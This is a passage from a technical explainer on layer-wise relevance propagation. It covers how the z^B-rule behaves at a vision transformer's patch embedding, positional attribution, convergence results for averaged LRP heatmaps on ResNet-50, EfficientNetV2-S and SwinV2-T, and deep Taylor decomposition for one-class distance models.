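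LRP is also spreading to networks that predict quantities instead of classes. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies a version of AttnLRP to a transformer that forecasts time series. It averages the absolute relevance of each input over many examples and uses the result in place of the average squared derivative. The two measures can rank inputs differently, because relevance also depends on the input's magnitude.

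*Playing the network backward* (Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes the backward pass as a two-player game on an extended version of the network. Gradients and all the αβ-rules correspond to particular equilibria of this game. The z⁺-rule is one of the αβ-rules, so it now has a justification that doesn't use root points.

### The pixel step in a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 × 16 pixels. Its first layer, the patch embedding, multiplies each patch's colour values (768 for a 16 × 16 patch) by weights and adds a bias. No ReLU follows, so the outputs can be positive or negative.

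One can still compute the $z^B$-rule's fractions, and none is negative if the bounds are correct. But the relevances $R_j$ from above can now be negative, which can make pixel scores negative too. In the earlier two-layer example, neuron E's fractions for the three pixels were 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and neuron F's were 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. If E and F were embedding outputs with relevances of −0.5 and 1.5, the pixels would receive 0.35, −0.1 and 0.75. The second pixel's score is negative even though the sum is correct and the bounds are exact.

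The Taylor argument fails for negative outputs because the $z^B$-rule searches for a root in the direction that lowers the output, while a negative output has to rise to reach zero. Without its ReLU, the example neuron outputs −0.9 for the image (0, 0.9, 0.2). The root on the rule's line is (0, 0.45, 1.1), where the third pixel is brighter than white. One could repair this by searching towards the opposite corner of the box whenever the output is negative. Here, this gives the root (0.5, 0.45, 0.6), which is a possible image.

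Correct bounds matter more in a vision transformer than in VGG-11. They can move relevance anywhere within a patch, up to 15 pixels, whereas in VGG-11 they moved it by at most two pixels in each direction.

Available software treats the patch embedding in different ways. The γ-rule, which Achtibat and colleagues use for the linear layers of vision transformers, can also be applied to this layer. Like the z-rule, it multiplies each weight by the pixel value. The usual preprocessing turns a colour value equal to the dataset's average into zero, so that value receives no relevance, regardless of the surrounding pixels. The same happens in the fast formulation of AttnLRP, which multiplies the input by a modified gradient. Zennit's preset `EpsilonGammaBox` would apply the $z^B$-rule to the patch embedding if it is the first convolution, but Zennit uses the ordinary gradient of the softmax unless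 a special rule is supplied for it.

Vision transformers also add a position vector to each patch embedding to record where the patch came from. If the patch contributes 0.5 to an embedding value and its position contributes 0.3, a proportional rule assigns three eighths of the relevance to the position, and this part never reaches the pixels. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls positional attribution the missing ingredient in explaining transformers. Ali and colleagues did not separate the relevance of patches from that of positions, since they measured conservation at the embeddings with positions already added.

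### LRP settings on current image networks

*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, CVPR Findings poster, 2026) compares LRP settings on ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2-S and the transformer SwinV2-T. Its "value bounds" limit the relevance scores and are unrelated to the pixel bounds $l_i$ and $h_i$.

The purpose of these limits is to determine how many heatmaps one has to average before the average settles, for instance when explaining many noisy copies of an image. For the αβ-rule with $\alpha = 1 + \beta$, Binder and colleagues show that the limits do not depend on the size of the network's weights, whereas their limit for the gradient does. If the starting relevance is 1 and $\beta = 0$, every score lies between 0 and 1. For a network of $n$ layers and $\beta > 0$, the range has a width of at most

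$$2^{n-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{n-1}.$$

With 50 layers and $\beta = 1$, this is about $10^{30}$. The guarantee has no practical value in that case, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and altered each by adding noise or by changing its colours. For each photograph, they averaged the heatmaps of two separate sets of copies and measured the difference between the averages. The supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* gives the median difference for the squared gradient divided by that for LRP. A value above 1 therefore favours LRP. These are the ratios for 100 copies per set, after scaling the averages to equal length:

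| Network | Alteration | β = 0 | β = 1 | γ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Noise | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Colour | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | Noise | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | Colour | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| SwinV2-T | Noise | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| SwinV2-T | Colour | 4.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Only $\beta = 0$ was consistently more stable than the gradient. Without the scaling, its ratios were in the hundreds or far higher, largely because the scores differ in size. The results for the γ-rule also changed between versions. For EfficientNetV2-S with 25 noisy copies and no scaling, the ratio at γ = 1,000 was about 2,200 in the September 2025 preprint and is 0.9 in the published supplement. An automatically tuned variant, "lifted γ", reaches about 1,300 in the same comparison.

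Stability is not necessarily good, since a heatmap that never changed would converge at once. The setting $\beta = 0$ corresponds to the z⁺-rule, whose heatmaps also vary little from class to class. Binder and colleagues use the independence from weight size to explain why LRP heatmaps change so little when the upper layers are randomized.

The supplement also tests faithfulness by removing the most relevant parts of the image first. Results got worse when β was too high or γ too low. In the supplement's example for SwinV2-T, a γ of 10 is too low and 1,000 is suitable, while Montavon's code for VGG-16 uses 0.25, so settings chosen for one network may not suit another.

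### What the idea needs from a model

Kauffmann and colleagues applied deep Taylor decomposition to one-class models, which learn only from normal examples and score how unusual a new input is. These models have no classes and do not have to contain ReLU neurons.

In the simplest case, the score is the distance from the input $x$ to a single normal example $m$. This score has an obvious root at $m$, and it falls at a constant rate along the straight line from $x$ to $m$. Expanding just short of $m$ therefore leaves no residual, and input $i$ receives

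$$R_i = \frac{(x_i - m_i)^2}{\|x - m\|}.$$

For $x = (0.8, 0.2, 0)$ and $m = (0.5, 0.5, 0)$, the distance is 0.424, and the first two inputs receive 0.212 each. The relevances are positive and conservative, as for a ReLU neuron.

If the score is the squared distance, the root is still at $m$, but the slope there is zero, so a first-order expansion at the root assigns zero to every input. The exact argument therefore holds only if there is a root and the slope stays constant all the way to it.
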